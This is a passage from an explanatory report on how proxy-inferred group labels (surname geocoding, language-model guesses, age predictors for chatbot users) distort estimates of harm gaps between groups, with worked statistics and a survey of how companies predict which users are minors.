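Language and country are at least partly visible in a chatbot's logs, but an operator often has only a guess about each user's ethnicity, gender or age. Errors in those guesses carry over into any estimate of the gap in harm between groups. Even fairly accurate guesses can make a real gap look smaller, or make one appear where none exists.

### Names and text as proxies

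The best-studied proxy comes from American lending. Auto lenders and other non-mortgage lenders generally may not collect customers' race or ethnicity, according to the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. The CFPB, or Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, checks whether lenders discriminate. To do so without race data, it adopted a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with census figures on how common a surname is in each group and then adjusts for the person's address:

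P(group | surname, place) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black people in the country are four times as likely as white people to live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its relative likelihood of living there gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black people and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white people. A resident with that surname therefore has a 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.6) = 73% probability of being Black.

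Multiplying the two figures assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are spread across neighbourhoods in the same way. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites Greengard and Gelman's analysis of the bias this assumption introduces.

A chatbot operator rarely has a user's street address, but it may have their first name. The OpenAI study of ChatGPT use described earlier used first names to classify users by gender. Quartz reported that the researchers excluded ambiguous names and names missing from their reference lists. The estimated gender split could therefore be misleading if men and women differ in how often their names are ambiguous.

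A chatbot also can't react to the name on an account unless it has access to that name. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats, according to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024).

An operator can also infer traits from the conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to infer a user's country and gender from their chat history. In its sample answer, the model infers Germany from mentions of the Deutsche Bahn and a local beer garden. The gender instructions allow only "Male" or "Female", so the model would mislabel every nonbinary user. When traits are inferred from text, the group label and the harm label come from the same words, which is a further drawback for harm monitoring.

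### Threshold and weighted estimates

BISG supported a $98 million case against an auto lender, and the case drew criticism partly because the method appeared to exaggerate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) investigates this apparent exaggeration by analysing two ways of estimating a gap from membership probabilities.

The threshold estimator assigns each person to a group if the probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 80%. It drops anyone who doesn't reach the cut-off for any group, then compares the groups' average outcomes. The weighted estimator keeps everyone and splits each person between the groups. Someone with a 73% probability of being Black counts as 0.73 of a Black person and 0.27 of a white person:

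estimated rate for a group = sum of (probability × outcome) / sum of probabilities

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A bank approves every loan in the rich neighbourhood and none in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. With a cut-off of 50%, the threshold estimator classifies everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, so it gives a gap of 100 points. The weighted estimator gives the correct gap of 40 points.

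It succeeds here because neighbours have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. To see what happens when they do not, let A be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, let Y be 1 for people who suffer the harm and 0 for others, and let Z be the proxy. With enough data, and if the probabilities are correct, the weighted estimate of the group's harm rate approaches

E[P(A = 1 | Z) × Y] / P(A = 1) = E[E(A | Z) × E(Y | Z)] / P(A = 1)

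where E means the average. The true rate is

E[A × Y] / P(A = 1) = E[E(A × Y | Z)] / P(A = 1)

The difference between E(A × Y | Z) and E(A | Z) × E(Y | Z) is the covariance of membership and harm among people with the same proxy value. Subtracting the true rate from the estimate therefore gives

bias = −E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] / P(A = 1)

The covariance is positive when group members suffer more harm than non-members with the same proxy values, such as the same surname and neighbourhood. The estimate for the group is then too low, because it attributes some of the members' harm to those non-members. If members suffer less harm than the non-members, the estimate is too high. Dividing by the group's share makes the same covariance distort the estimate more for a small group.

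Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include the applicants' self-reported race. They used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. The threshold estimator overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Higher cut-offs increased the overstatement and also raised the share of applicants left unclassified, from 6.5% at a cut-off of 50% to 63% at 90%. The weighted estimator understated the gaps, since most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

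The lower cut-off was more accurate only because two opposing errors partly cancelled. An operator without true labels could not know which cut-off to choose.

### When errors are unrelated to harm

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's one million users are teenagers, and 2% of teenagers and 0.5% of adults suffer some harm. A model labels 88% of teenagers correctly and wrongly labels 5% of adults as teenagers. If its errors have nothing to do with harm, the numbers are:

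| | Users | Harmed users |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers labelled as teenagers | 88,000 | 1,760 |
| Adults labelled as teenagers | 45,000 | 225 |
| Teenagers labelled as adults | 12,000 | 240 |
| Adults labelled as adults | 855,000 | 4,275 |

The measured harm rate is 1,985 of 133,000, or 1.49%, for people inferred to be teenagers and 4,515 of 867,000, or 0.52%, for people inferred to be adults. The measured gap is therefore 0.97 percentage points, although the true gap is 1.5.

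The size of this shrinkage, which statisticians call attenuation, depends on two figures. Precision here is 88,000 of the 133,000 supposed teenagers, or 66.2%. Negative predictive value is the share of supposed non-members who really are non-members, here 855,000 of 867,000, or 98.6%. Each measured rate is a mixture of the two true rates:

rate for supposed teenagers = precision × teenage rate + (1 − precision) × adult rate

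rate for supposed adults = (1 − negative predictive value) × teenage rate + negative predictive value × adult rate

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = true gap × (precision + negative predictive value − 1)

In the example, that is 1.5 × (0.662 + 0.986 − 1), or 0.97. An operator that knows both figures can divide by 0.648 to recover the true gap. (Errors in the harm label need the separate correction described for languages.)

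Precision falls as the group gets smaller. If only 1% of users were teenagers, the same model would have a precision of about 15%, and the 1.5-point gap would appear as 0.22 points.

The type of error also affects the measured gap. If the model made only 10,000 errors among the original million users, the measured gap would be 1.48 points if they were all missed teenagers and 1.36 if they were all adults labelled as teenagers. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) describes a related result by Awasthi and colleagues that, for a fixed number of errors, the best model for measuring a gap is the one whose errors fall most unequally on the two groups.

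The weighted estimator does worse in this example. It counts each person labelled a teenager as 66.2% of a teenager and each person labelled an adult as 1.4% of a teenager, which gives harm rates of 1.38% for teenagers and 0.57% for adults, a gap of only 0.81 points. Teenagers suffer more harm than adults with the same label, so the covariance is positive and the estimate for teenagers is too low.

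### When errors are linked to harm

A model that infers age from conversations may be more likely to mistake an adult for a teenager when the adult is in distress, perhaps because the person writes about loneliness and arguments with parents. Suppose the model still mislabels 45,000 adults, but these now include 1,800 of the 4,500 harmed adults instead of 225. The measured harm rates become 3,560 of 133,000 (2.68%) for people labeled as minors and 2,940 of 867,000 (0.34%) for people labeled as adults. The measured gap is then 2.34 points, while the true gap is 1.5. The model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

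The measured gap is too small when the model misclassifies fewer than about 19% of harmed adults as teenagers, and too large when it misclassifies more. The table compares the estimates, in percentage points, under different patterns of error. The last column shows the measured gap divided by 0.648.

| Pattern of errors | True gap | Threshold | Weighted | Corrected for attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
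| Unrelated to harm | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.50 |
| 40% of harmed adults labelled as teenagers | 1.5 | 2.34 | 1.94 | 3.61 |
| 60% of harmed teenagers labelled as adults | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 40% of harmed adults labelled as teenagers, with a harm rate of 0.5% in both groups | 0 | 1.37 | 1.13 | 2.11 |

In the second and fourth rows, the estimated gap was already too big, and the correction makes it bigger. The third row could arise if teenagers in serious trouble write more like adults, and a large gap would then be easy to overlook.

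An operator may be able to use two estimates to bound the true gap. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) compares the weighted estimate with a linear one, the slope of a line fitted to outcomes against membership probabilities. With only two labels, this slope equals the corrected figure in the table. The true gap lies between the two estimates if two covariances have the same sign. One is between harm and membership among people with the same membership probability, and the other is between harm and that probability among people who are actually in the same group.

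The signs differ in the second row of the table. Adults labelled as teenagers have a harm rate of 4%, twice the rate of real teenagers with the same label. The true gap of 1.5 falls below the range from 1.94 to 3.61.

### Language models as the proxy

Language models can guess ethnicity from a name without census tables. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested this on voters in Florida and North Carolina, whose registration records include self-reported race. In a Florida sample with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, Gemini 3 Flash classified 83.8% correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG. The model correctly identified 81.7% of Black voters, compared with 48.8% for BISG, probably because the model also used first and middle names. It was also less likely than BISG to label members of minorities in wealthier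 neighbourhoods as white, an error that would distort comparisons of outcomes related to income.

Outside the United States, accuracy varied more between groups. In Lebanon, where voter records include religious sect, the same model identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, whose names may overlap with those of other Christian groups.

*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, 2026) replaces the census surname frequencies in BISG with lists of surnames typical of each group, generated by a language model. Combining these lists with data on where each group lives gives membership probabilities for ethnic groups and countries that have no suitable surname tables.

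More accurate group labels do not necessarily give a more accurate estimate of the gap between groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compared three language models with older tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters. The true difference between white and Black voters in Democratic registration was 52.9 percentage points. Assigning each voter to the most likely group understated the gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and weighting by probability understated it by 58% to 81%.

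A newer method called BIRDiE came within 1.2 points when it used BISG's probabilities. It estimates race and the outcome together, so each person's outcome also helps predict their race. McCartan and Fisher report that it reduced error by up to 84% in their own test on North Carolina voters. BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. This assumption worked well for party registration but could fail for a chatbot, for example if recent immigrants have distinctive surnames and also get worse answers than other members of their ethnic group.

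Refusals are another source of bias. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models Pipal and colleagues tested, gave no label for about half of the voters, either declining or answering "Unknown". It was right about 89.3% of the voters it did label, but an older tool, pyethnicity, was right about 90.0% of those same voters, so Haiku's apparent advantage came from skipping hard cases. The missing labels fell disproportionately on older Black voters, which inflated the age difference between white and Black voters (truly 4.3 years) by 6.0 years. Filling in the missing labels with another tool's guesses removed this selection effect, but not the effect of wrong labels.

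### The range of gaps that fit the data

The corrections so far depend on assumptions about who is misclassified. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) asked what an analyst can conclude without such assumptions. The analyst has one dataset with outcomes and proxies, such as chat logs, and another with proxies and group membership, such as a census. Neither dataset contains both outcomes and group membership.

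In the teenage example, the operator knows that 133,000 users have the teenage label and that, of these, 88,000 are teenagers and 1,985 suffered harm. It does not know how many of the 1,985 are teenagers. Any number from zero to 1,985 fits the totals, because a table of harm by age group has four unknown entries and the totals give only three independent equations.

More data of the same kind would make the totals more precise but would not fill in that table. Kallus and colleagues proved that the gap is not identifiable unless the proxy perfectly predicts either membership or the outcome, or the analyst adds an assumption. "Not identifiable" means that different true gaps would produce exactly the same data.

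The estimated gap can depend on the choice of assumption. The weighted estimate of 0.81 points is right if teenagers and adults with the same label suffer equal harm. The corrected estimate of 1.5 points is right if users in the same true age group suffer equal harm whichever label they have. Both assumptions fit the same logs, but they can't both be true when there is a real gap and the proxy makes mistakes.

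Kallus and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole range of gaps that fit the data. The analyst finds the ends of the range by assigning as much of the harm as possible to one group, then as much as possible to the other. Here all 6,500 harmed users could be teenagers, which gives rates of 6.5% for teenagers and zero for adults, or all could be adults, which gives zero and 0.72%. The gap could be anywhere from −0.72 to +6.5 percentage points.

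That is no better than having no proxy, because the model's errors outnumber the harms. The model labels 45,000 adults as teenagers and 12,000 teenagers as adults, so every harmed user in each labeled group could be misclassified. If it misclassified only 100 teenagers and 100 adults, the range would narrow to about 1.4 to 1.6 points.

Real examples vary just as much. Kallus and colleagues used county and income as proxies for race in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications. The resulting ranges contained the true gaps but were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. Their results were more conclusive for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. There the proxy was genetic markers, which predict both race and the right dose well, and every value in the range meant that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to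 other patients who did.

Bharti and colleagues derived a worst-case limit on the gap that requires only the measured rates and the proxy's error rates. They studied differences in how often a classifier is right or wrong about each group, but the method extends to other gaps. When the two kinds of proxy error are equally common, the limit simplifies to

largest possible gap = measured gap + u × (1/r₁ + 1/r₀)

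where u is the number of errors of each kind as a share of all cases, and r₁ and r₀ are the shares of cases that the proxy puts in each group.

Suppose an operator examines 1,000 conversations with suicidal users and labels 400 users as teenagers and 600 as adults, mislabeling ten teenagers and ten adults. The chatbot gives a suitable crisis line to 70% of those labeled teenagers and 90% of those labeled adults. The true gap is at most 20 + 1 × (2.5 + 1.67), or about 24 points. Counting the possible cases directly shows that it is at least about 16 points, so the operator can be confident that the problem is serious.

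This limit applies only if, within each label, the share of people mislabelled is smaller than both the measured rate and 100% minus that rate. The condition holds in the crisis-line example but fails for the rare harm above, where 34% of those labelled as teenagers are adults and the measured harm rate is only 1.49%. Such limits are therefore more useful for assessing how well a chatbot handles a known situation than for estimating how often a rare harm occurs.

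Bharti and colleagues also tested their method on chest X-rays, with a model that predicted patients' sex with 2.3% error. Without using recorded sex, they could guarantee that a classifier's rate of detecting abnormalities differed between men and women by no more than about ten points. Adjusting the classifier lowered that limit to six. But in a simulation where the proxy's errors were unequal, making the classifier treat the inferred groups equally raised one of the worst-case gaps. An operator that adjusts a chatbot until the gap between inferred groups disappears could likewise leave a larger gap between the real groups.

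*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) proves a similar limit for prediction errors. A model's error for the true group is at most its error for the proxy group plus an amount that depends on the proxy's mistakes.

### What a small labelled sample adds

An operator can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by using a sample of users whose true group is known, for example from a voluntary survey. How much this helps depends on which users the operator asks.

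If the operator surveyed 1,000 teenagers and 1,000 adults and ignored everyone else, it would expect to find about 20 harmed teenagers and five harmed adults. It would estimate the gap at 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.0. Alternatively, it could survey 1,000 users the model labeled as teenagers and 1,000 it labeled as adults to measure precision and negative predictive value. Applying the correction to all one million users would then shrink the margin to about 0.13 points, but this margin is valid only if the model's errors are unrelated to harm.

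To test that, the operator needs the true ages of harmed users specifically. Suppose it learns the ages of 200 harmed users labeled as teenagers and 200 labeled as adults. In the original example, about 89% of the first sample and 5% of the second would be teenagers. Applying these shares to all 1,985 harmed users labeled as teenagers and 4,515 labeled as adults gives about 2,000 harmed teenagers. If the operator already knows that 100,000 of its users are teenagers, it can estimate the gap as 1.5 points, with a margin of about 0.18, without assuming anything about how the model's errors relate to harm. If the model were labeling distressed adults as teenagers, as in the second row of the table, only about 49% of the first sample would be teenagers, and the same calculation would still give 1.5 points.

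A smaller sample may be enough to check whether the two covariances have the same sign, and so whether the true gap lies between the weighted and linear estimates.

All of these calculations assume that the people who answer resemble those who don't. Someone in crisis may ignore a survey, and sending them one may be wrong. If harmed adults answered twice as often as harmed teenagers, the sample would contain too few teenagers and the estimated gap would be too small.

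## Predicting which users are minors

An age-prediction system estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. Unlike the group estimates in the previous section, these estimates determine which version of the product a person gets. To build one, an operator chooses signals, collects accounts whose holders' ages it knows, and trains a model to score every account. The operator then sets the score at which it treats someone as a minor. It also needs a rule for users it can't classify, a way for adults to correct mistakes, and a plan for updating predictions as people's behaviour changes.

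### Choosing the signals

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes predicting a user's age from how long the account has existed, the hours when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated. The company's help page also lists the general topics the user talks about.

Like most signals in a chatbot's logs, these are weak evidence on their own. An account that has existed for four years could belong to an adult or to a 17-year-old who joined at 13. *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that an Instagram user who is offline during school hours is likely to be of school age. But that pattern disappears in the summer holidays, and an adult whose employer blocks the app is also offline during those hours. A question about fractions could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher.

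The model therefore combines signals. Suppose 10% of users are minors, or odds of 1 to 9. Homework questions are six times as common among minors as among adults, and silence during school hours is twice as common. If the two signals are independent within each age group, an account with both has odds of 12 to 9, or a 57% probability of belonging to a minor. But many adults who ask homework questions are teachers, who are also silent during school hours. If silence adds no information once the model has seen homework questions, the odds are only 6 to 9, or 40%. The model can learn how much the signals overlap only from users whose ages the operator knows.

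### Finding true ages to learn from

Every source of true ages over-represents some kinds of user.

| Source | Who supplies the ages | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Age stated at sign-up | Minors who admit their age, and adults mixed with minors who lied | The model learns to treat minors who lie as adults |
| Verification after a flag | Mostly adults who resembled minors and objected | Accounts that resemble minors seem to belong to adults |
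| Checks on a changed birth date | People who first gave an age under 18 | Minors who lied from the start are missing |
| Parents | Teenagers whose parents supervise their accounts | Unsupervised teenagers are missing |
| Paid volunteers with verified ages | People willing to show a face or document | People who avoid such checks are missing |
| Invented conversations | A language model or a writer | The "teenagers" may be stereotypes |

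Some companies already run checks that could supply such ages. Meta requires an identity document or a face scan from anyone who tries to change their birth date from under 18 to over 18, according to its *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026). It has also begun asking American parents to check the ages on their teenagers' accounts.

Stated ages are the cheapest source. Few adults claim to be under 18, so the "minor" labels are mostly right, but the "adult" labels include every child who lied. If a model learns to predict who states an age under 18, its score approaches

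score = probability that the user is a minor × share of such minors who state their true age

If half of all minors give their true age, regardless of how they use the chatbot, a model trained on stated ages will give a score of 45% to an account with a 90% chance of belonging to a minor. The operator can correct this by doubling every score. The correction fails if honesty varies with how minors use the chatbot, as it probably does. Suppose minors hold 80% of the accounts that mostly ask about homework, and 75% of those minors gave their true age. Minors also hold 40% of the accounts that mostly want romantic roleplay, but only 10% of those minors gave their true age. The homework accounts would score 60%, which doubles to an impossible 120%. The roleplay accounts would score 4%, which doubles to only 8%, so the model would miss the minors who most need the protections.

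The product's age restrictions also distort the training data. Teenagers who admit their age get a restricted version, so their conversations contain less roleplay and more refusals. A model trained on these conversations may learn to recognise the restricted version instead of the teenagers.

Appeals supply more reliable ages, but they correct only the mistake of flagging adults as minors. Suppose a model flags 700 minors and 300 adults, and misses another 300 minors. If 200 of the adults verify their age, training on those 200 examples will lower the model's scores for similar accounts, some of which belong to minors. The 300 missed minors have no reason to appeal. After retraining, the model may flag fewer adults and miss more minors, and the operator would see only that complaints had fallen. To avoid this, the operator could pay a random sample of users to verify their ages, including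 people the model scored as adults.

### Setting the threshold and the default

A score has no effect until the operator chooses a threshold. Suppose 100 of 2,000 accounts belong to minors. With a threshold of 0.8, a model might flag 50 minors and 20 adults. With a threshold of 0.3, it might flag 90 minors and 300 adults.

The operator also has to decide how to treat new or rarely used accounts, which provide little evidence of the user's age. OpenAI defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. Google does something similar in Europe, where it has used age estimation since 2020. It runs its model on the account of anyone who claims to be 18 or older, and applies basic protections until it is confident that the user is an adult (Kroeber-Riel, 2025, *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe*).

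Placing users in the teenage version when their age is unclear may be a suitable way to treat individual accounts, but it is a bad way to count minors. If an operator places 10,000 unclassifiable accounts in that version and 800 of them belong to minors, the group's harm rate will mostly describe adults. For monitoring, the operator should keep the model's score separate from the product version each person receives.

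Predictions also go out of date. Users turn 18, change their habits at the start of a school holiday, or hand an old tablet to a younger sibling. OpenAI updates its predictions over time and may move an account from the adult version to the teenage one. It moves an account to the adult version when it determines that the user is an adult, or when a verified birth date shows that they have turned 18.

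### The systems companies use

OpenAI launched a separate version of its chatbot for teenagers on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically gives this version to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. Constantin reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that OpenAI expected to complete the global rollout within two weeks.

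If an updated prediction moves an adult into the teenage version, they keep their account and get an email and a prompt to verify their age through a company called Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. After verification, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account.

Anthropic's chatbot Claude has no version for teenagers. Users must confirm that they are at least 18 when they set up an account, and Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. To get the account back, the user has to pass an age check by the verification company Yoti, using a face scan, an identity document or Yoti's app, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. The page does not list the signals used to flag accounts. An adult flagged by mistake loses the whole service until they verify their age, whereas on ChatGPT they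 lose some content and features. That gives Anthropic a reason to want stronger evidence before it acts, and makes it much harder to treat uncertain users as minors by default.

Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the change followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. Australia's eSafety Commissioner says teenagers can still use some restricted features for up to two hours a day.

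In the weeks before Character.AI banned minors from its chatbots, it judged users' ages by the type of character they chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Most general chatbots lack this signal, which is imperfect because adults may like the same characters as teenagers. The system introduced with the ban first analyses account data. Users it flags can submit a selfie, and if that fails, Persona asks for an identity document (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The rollout was gradual, and in November 2025 users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand said they had seen no age checks.

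Google and Meta can use far more than a chat log to predict a user's age. In the United States, Google's model uses account holders' searches and the categories of YouTube videos they have watched, according to Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*. YouTube also uses the age of the account, and it applies the prediction regardless of the birthday the user gave.

Meta looks for mentions of birthdays and school grades in posts, comments, captions and profile descriptions. In some countries its software also scans photos and videos for signs that the account holder is under 13. In July 2026 Meta corrected its description of this feature to state that it uses no biometric data and recognises only general visual patterns. Ortutay reports that Meta also considers who a person's friends are. Under a settlement with American states, it must check the friends of any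 user it removes for being under 13. These checks may find classmates who also lied about their age, but a prediction about one person can then lead to checks on others.

None of these companies' descriptions includes the weight of each signal, the threshold, or the source of the training ages. They also omit how often the model mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors, both overall and by language and country. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a model that learned from American school timetables works in a country where lessons end at one o'clock. Meta's settlement may reveal some of this because, according to Ortutay, it requires regular outside audits and sets goals for how often the company may judge a minor to be an adult.

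The face scans used to correct these predictions also only estimate age. The gaming site Roblox claims its scans are accurate to within one or two years for people between about 5 and 25. Even at that accuracy, a scan could mistake a 17-year-old for an adult or a 19-year-old for a minor.

### Judging age from the text alone

A chatbot inside another company's app may receive only the current conversation, with no account history. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for this situation. It uses a language model under fixed rules to make two decisions.

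The system first checks whether the task concerns the age, school stage or child-related risk of the speaker or another named participant. If it doesn't, the system does not infer age. A discussion of school policy, an unhappy message or a passing mention of a child is not enough. This check limits unnecessary profiling, such as estimating the age of everyone who mentions an exam.

The system then looks for evidence about the person writing. A woman's statement that her daughter is failing eighth grade, or a man's memory of skipping lessons at 14, does not count as evidence that the user is a minor. The system also disregards quoted material and the chatbot's own guesses. Every piece of direct evidence must be a short passage that a reviewer can find in the conversation.

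Strong evidence of age, such as a school assignment or a lasting adult responsibility, takes priority over weaker cues such as loneliness, family conflict and a youthful style. The weaker cues count only if several agree and nothing stronger contradicts them. This rule should make a model less likely to mistake distressed adults for teenagers, the problem described in the previous section.

If the evidence is insufficient, the system labels the user "not a minor". Zhang and colleagues stress that this does not confirm adulthood, and suggest that a real service could ask the user or apply a more cautious rule. An operator that copied the system's default would treat uncertain accounts as adults, whereas OpenAI treats them as minors.

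The researchers used 8,328 synthetic conversations in Chinese. About half were based on anonymised requests for emotional support, and the rest on topics from school textbooks and adult courses. Speakers stated their stage of life in the training conversations but only implied it in the 1,665 test conversations, where almost exactly half of the speakers were minors.

On this balanced test, the system had a precision of 94% and a sensitivity of 90%. The same language model with a simpler instruction had a precision of 83% and a sensitivity of 88%, so the extra rules mainly reduced the number of adults wrongly labelled as minors. Sensitivity fell to 86% when the system was not required to quote evidence, so that requirement did not make it miss more minors.

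These results would be worse in ordinary use. The system wrongly labelled about 6% of the adults in the test as minors. On a service where 5% of users are minors, the same error rates would give a precision of about 43%. The test also skipped the system's first step, which is deciding whether to infer age at all. In a separate test of that step, the system recognised 86% of the cases that called for an inference. If the two kinds of error are independent, the whole process would find roughly 78% of minors.

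Synthetic data may also make the task easier. Half of the data was about studying, and in that half, users were labeled minors if the material came from school textbooks and adults if it came from university or professional courses. But real parents and teachers also ask school-level questions, often without explaining why.

To see how hard the judgement is for people, the researchers asked 50 adults without special training to classify 40 conversations, most of them chosen to be difficult. Their average accuracy was 73%, ranging from 83% on the easy conversations to 55% on five borderline ones. The system's three runs scored 60%, 65% and 77.5% on the same 40. A majority vote of the 50 adults was right on 87% of the 38 conversations where the vote wasn't tied.

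Zhang and colleagues recommend human review for uncertain cases and warn against using the system's output alone to trigger serious automated action. But their results suggest that a single reviewer would do little better than chance on borderline conversations. Using several reviewers would be more reliable but would expose a possibly private conversation to more people.

### Estimating age from a voice

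Young children tend to talk to chatbots instead of typing, so their voices may be the best evidence of their age. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested whether general-purpose models that accept audio can tell a speaker's age from their voice. They gave the models recordings of 28 American children aged 5 to 10 and another 250 aged about 8 to 11. For each recording, they asked separately whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was.

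The models judged these children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their valid answers, depending on the model and the type of recording. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview had both the lowest rate, on clips of about 30 seconds, and the highest, on the same kind of classroom speech cut to six seconds. Because of refusals and technical errors, it gave valid answers for only about a third of the six-second clips. An age check's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how missing answers are counted. On those clips, the rate would be 14.7% if a service treated speakers as children whenever an answer was missing, and 80.1% if it treated them as adults.

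Many voice products convert speech to text before passing it to a model, so the model doesn't receive the sound of the child's voice. With only transcripts of the 30-second clips, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o each classified more than half of the children as over 13. With audio, the error rates were 11.6% for Gemini and 2.5% for OpenAI's model.

Children are more likely to pass an age check if a service lets them retry it. In a test with different kinds of background noise, Gemini wrongly answered that a child was over 13 only 6.1% of the time. But the researchers asked the question 27 times for each child, and 68% of the children passed as over 13 at least once.

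Some failures came from the software around the model. An early version of Google's software library encoded the audio twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string of characters. It still gave confident age estimates for most clips, averaging 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4, and described the children as having mature adult voices. After an update to the library, Gemini's estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

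During the study, OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview with a newer model, gpt-audio. On the recordings of the younger children, the new model refused all 924 requests to say whether the speaker was over 13, and never gave an age. A company that had tested its age check on the old model could not have relied on those test results after the switch.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. In 3.2% of paired answers, a model classified a child as not over 13 but the same child as over 18. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni classified speakers as over 13 in 39.5% of one set of clips, but its numeric age estimates were over 13 for only 8.9% of them.

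The software errors and the contradictions produced no warnings, so ordinary monitoring would have missed them. Stewart and colleagues recommend testing the whole path from recording to answer, logging the exact model and software versions, and repeating the test on a schedule. An operator could run this test by sending in recordings of people whose ages it knows and checking the answers.

The researchers also tried treating a speaker as over 13 only when the yes-or-no answer and the numerical estimate both supported it. This reduced the error rate to below 3% in ten of the twelve combinations of model and recording type, though in the worst case 23.6% of children were still treated as over 13 at least once. The rule must also wrongly classify some older speakers as children, but the study could not measure how many because all of its speakers were under 13.

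## Testing an age predictor and counting the cost of its errors

An age predictor can leave a minor in the adult version of a chatbot or move an adult into the version for teenagers. A useful test measures both mistakes on people whose ages the tester knows. When OpenAI launched its teenage version in August 2026, it had not said how accurate its predictor was in testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026).

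### What a credible test needs

The ages that users typed at sign-up can't serve as the correct answers for testing the predictor, because it is meant to find people who typed false ones. An operator can ask a random sample of users to verify their ages, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Suppose the sample includes 500 minors and the model flags 350 of them, a sensitivity of 70%. If 80% of the flagged minors verify their ages but only 40% of the missed ones do, since they have more to lose, the operator will count 280 flagged and 60 missed and measure a sensitivity of 82%.

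The sample also needs plenty of people close to their 18th birthday. Someone a month short of 18 uses a chatbot much as they will two months later, so most errors are likely to fall around that age. Suppose 18- to 20-year-olds make up 6% of adult users, and the model wrongly flags 35% of them as minors but only 2% of older adults. It then flags about 4% of all adults, and more than half of those are 18 to 20. A test that recruited only adults over 25 would produce an error rate of 2%. Results for each year of age are more informative than a single rate, partly because leaving a 13-year-old in the adult version is a worse mistake than leaving a 17-year-old there.

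Error rates may also differ by language, disability and culture. An adult with a learning disability may write in short, simple sentences and rely on parents for transport. In some countries, many adults live with their parents or return to school. A model trained mainly on data from American teenagers could mistake these for signs of youth. With 500 adults of known age in each of two groups, an operator could distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 8%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points on the difference. To compare adults with and without a disability, the operator would have to recruit people willing to disclose whether they have one.

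Some users get no prediction. Notebookcheck reported that on 18 August 2026, OpenAI's help page still said age prediction would reach the EU "in the coming weeks", as it had since January. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists as unknown how well OpenAI detects logged-out teenagers. If a model scores only 80% of minors and catches 88% of those it scores, it catches about 70% of all minors.

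Companies have described their age-prediction systems without giving error rates. OpenAI wrote in January that deploying age prediction "helps us learn which signals improve accuracy", which suggests the company measures accuracy in some form on live users. The test by Zhang and colleagues has published error rates, but it used synthetic conversations in Chinese, and half of the speakers were minors.

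### From a balanced test to a real service

That last feature makes the measured precision much higher than it would be in ordinary use. In that test, Zhang and colleagues' system found 90.4% of the minors and wrongly flagged about 6.2% of the adults.

Neither the 90.4% nor the 6.2% depends on how many minors are in the test, but precision does:

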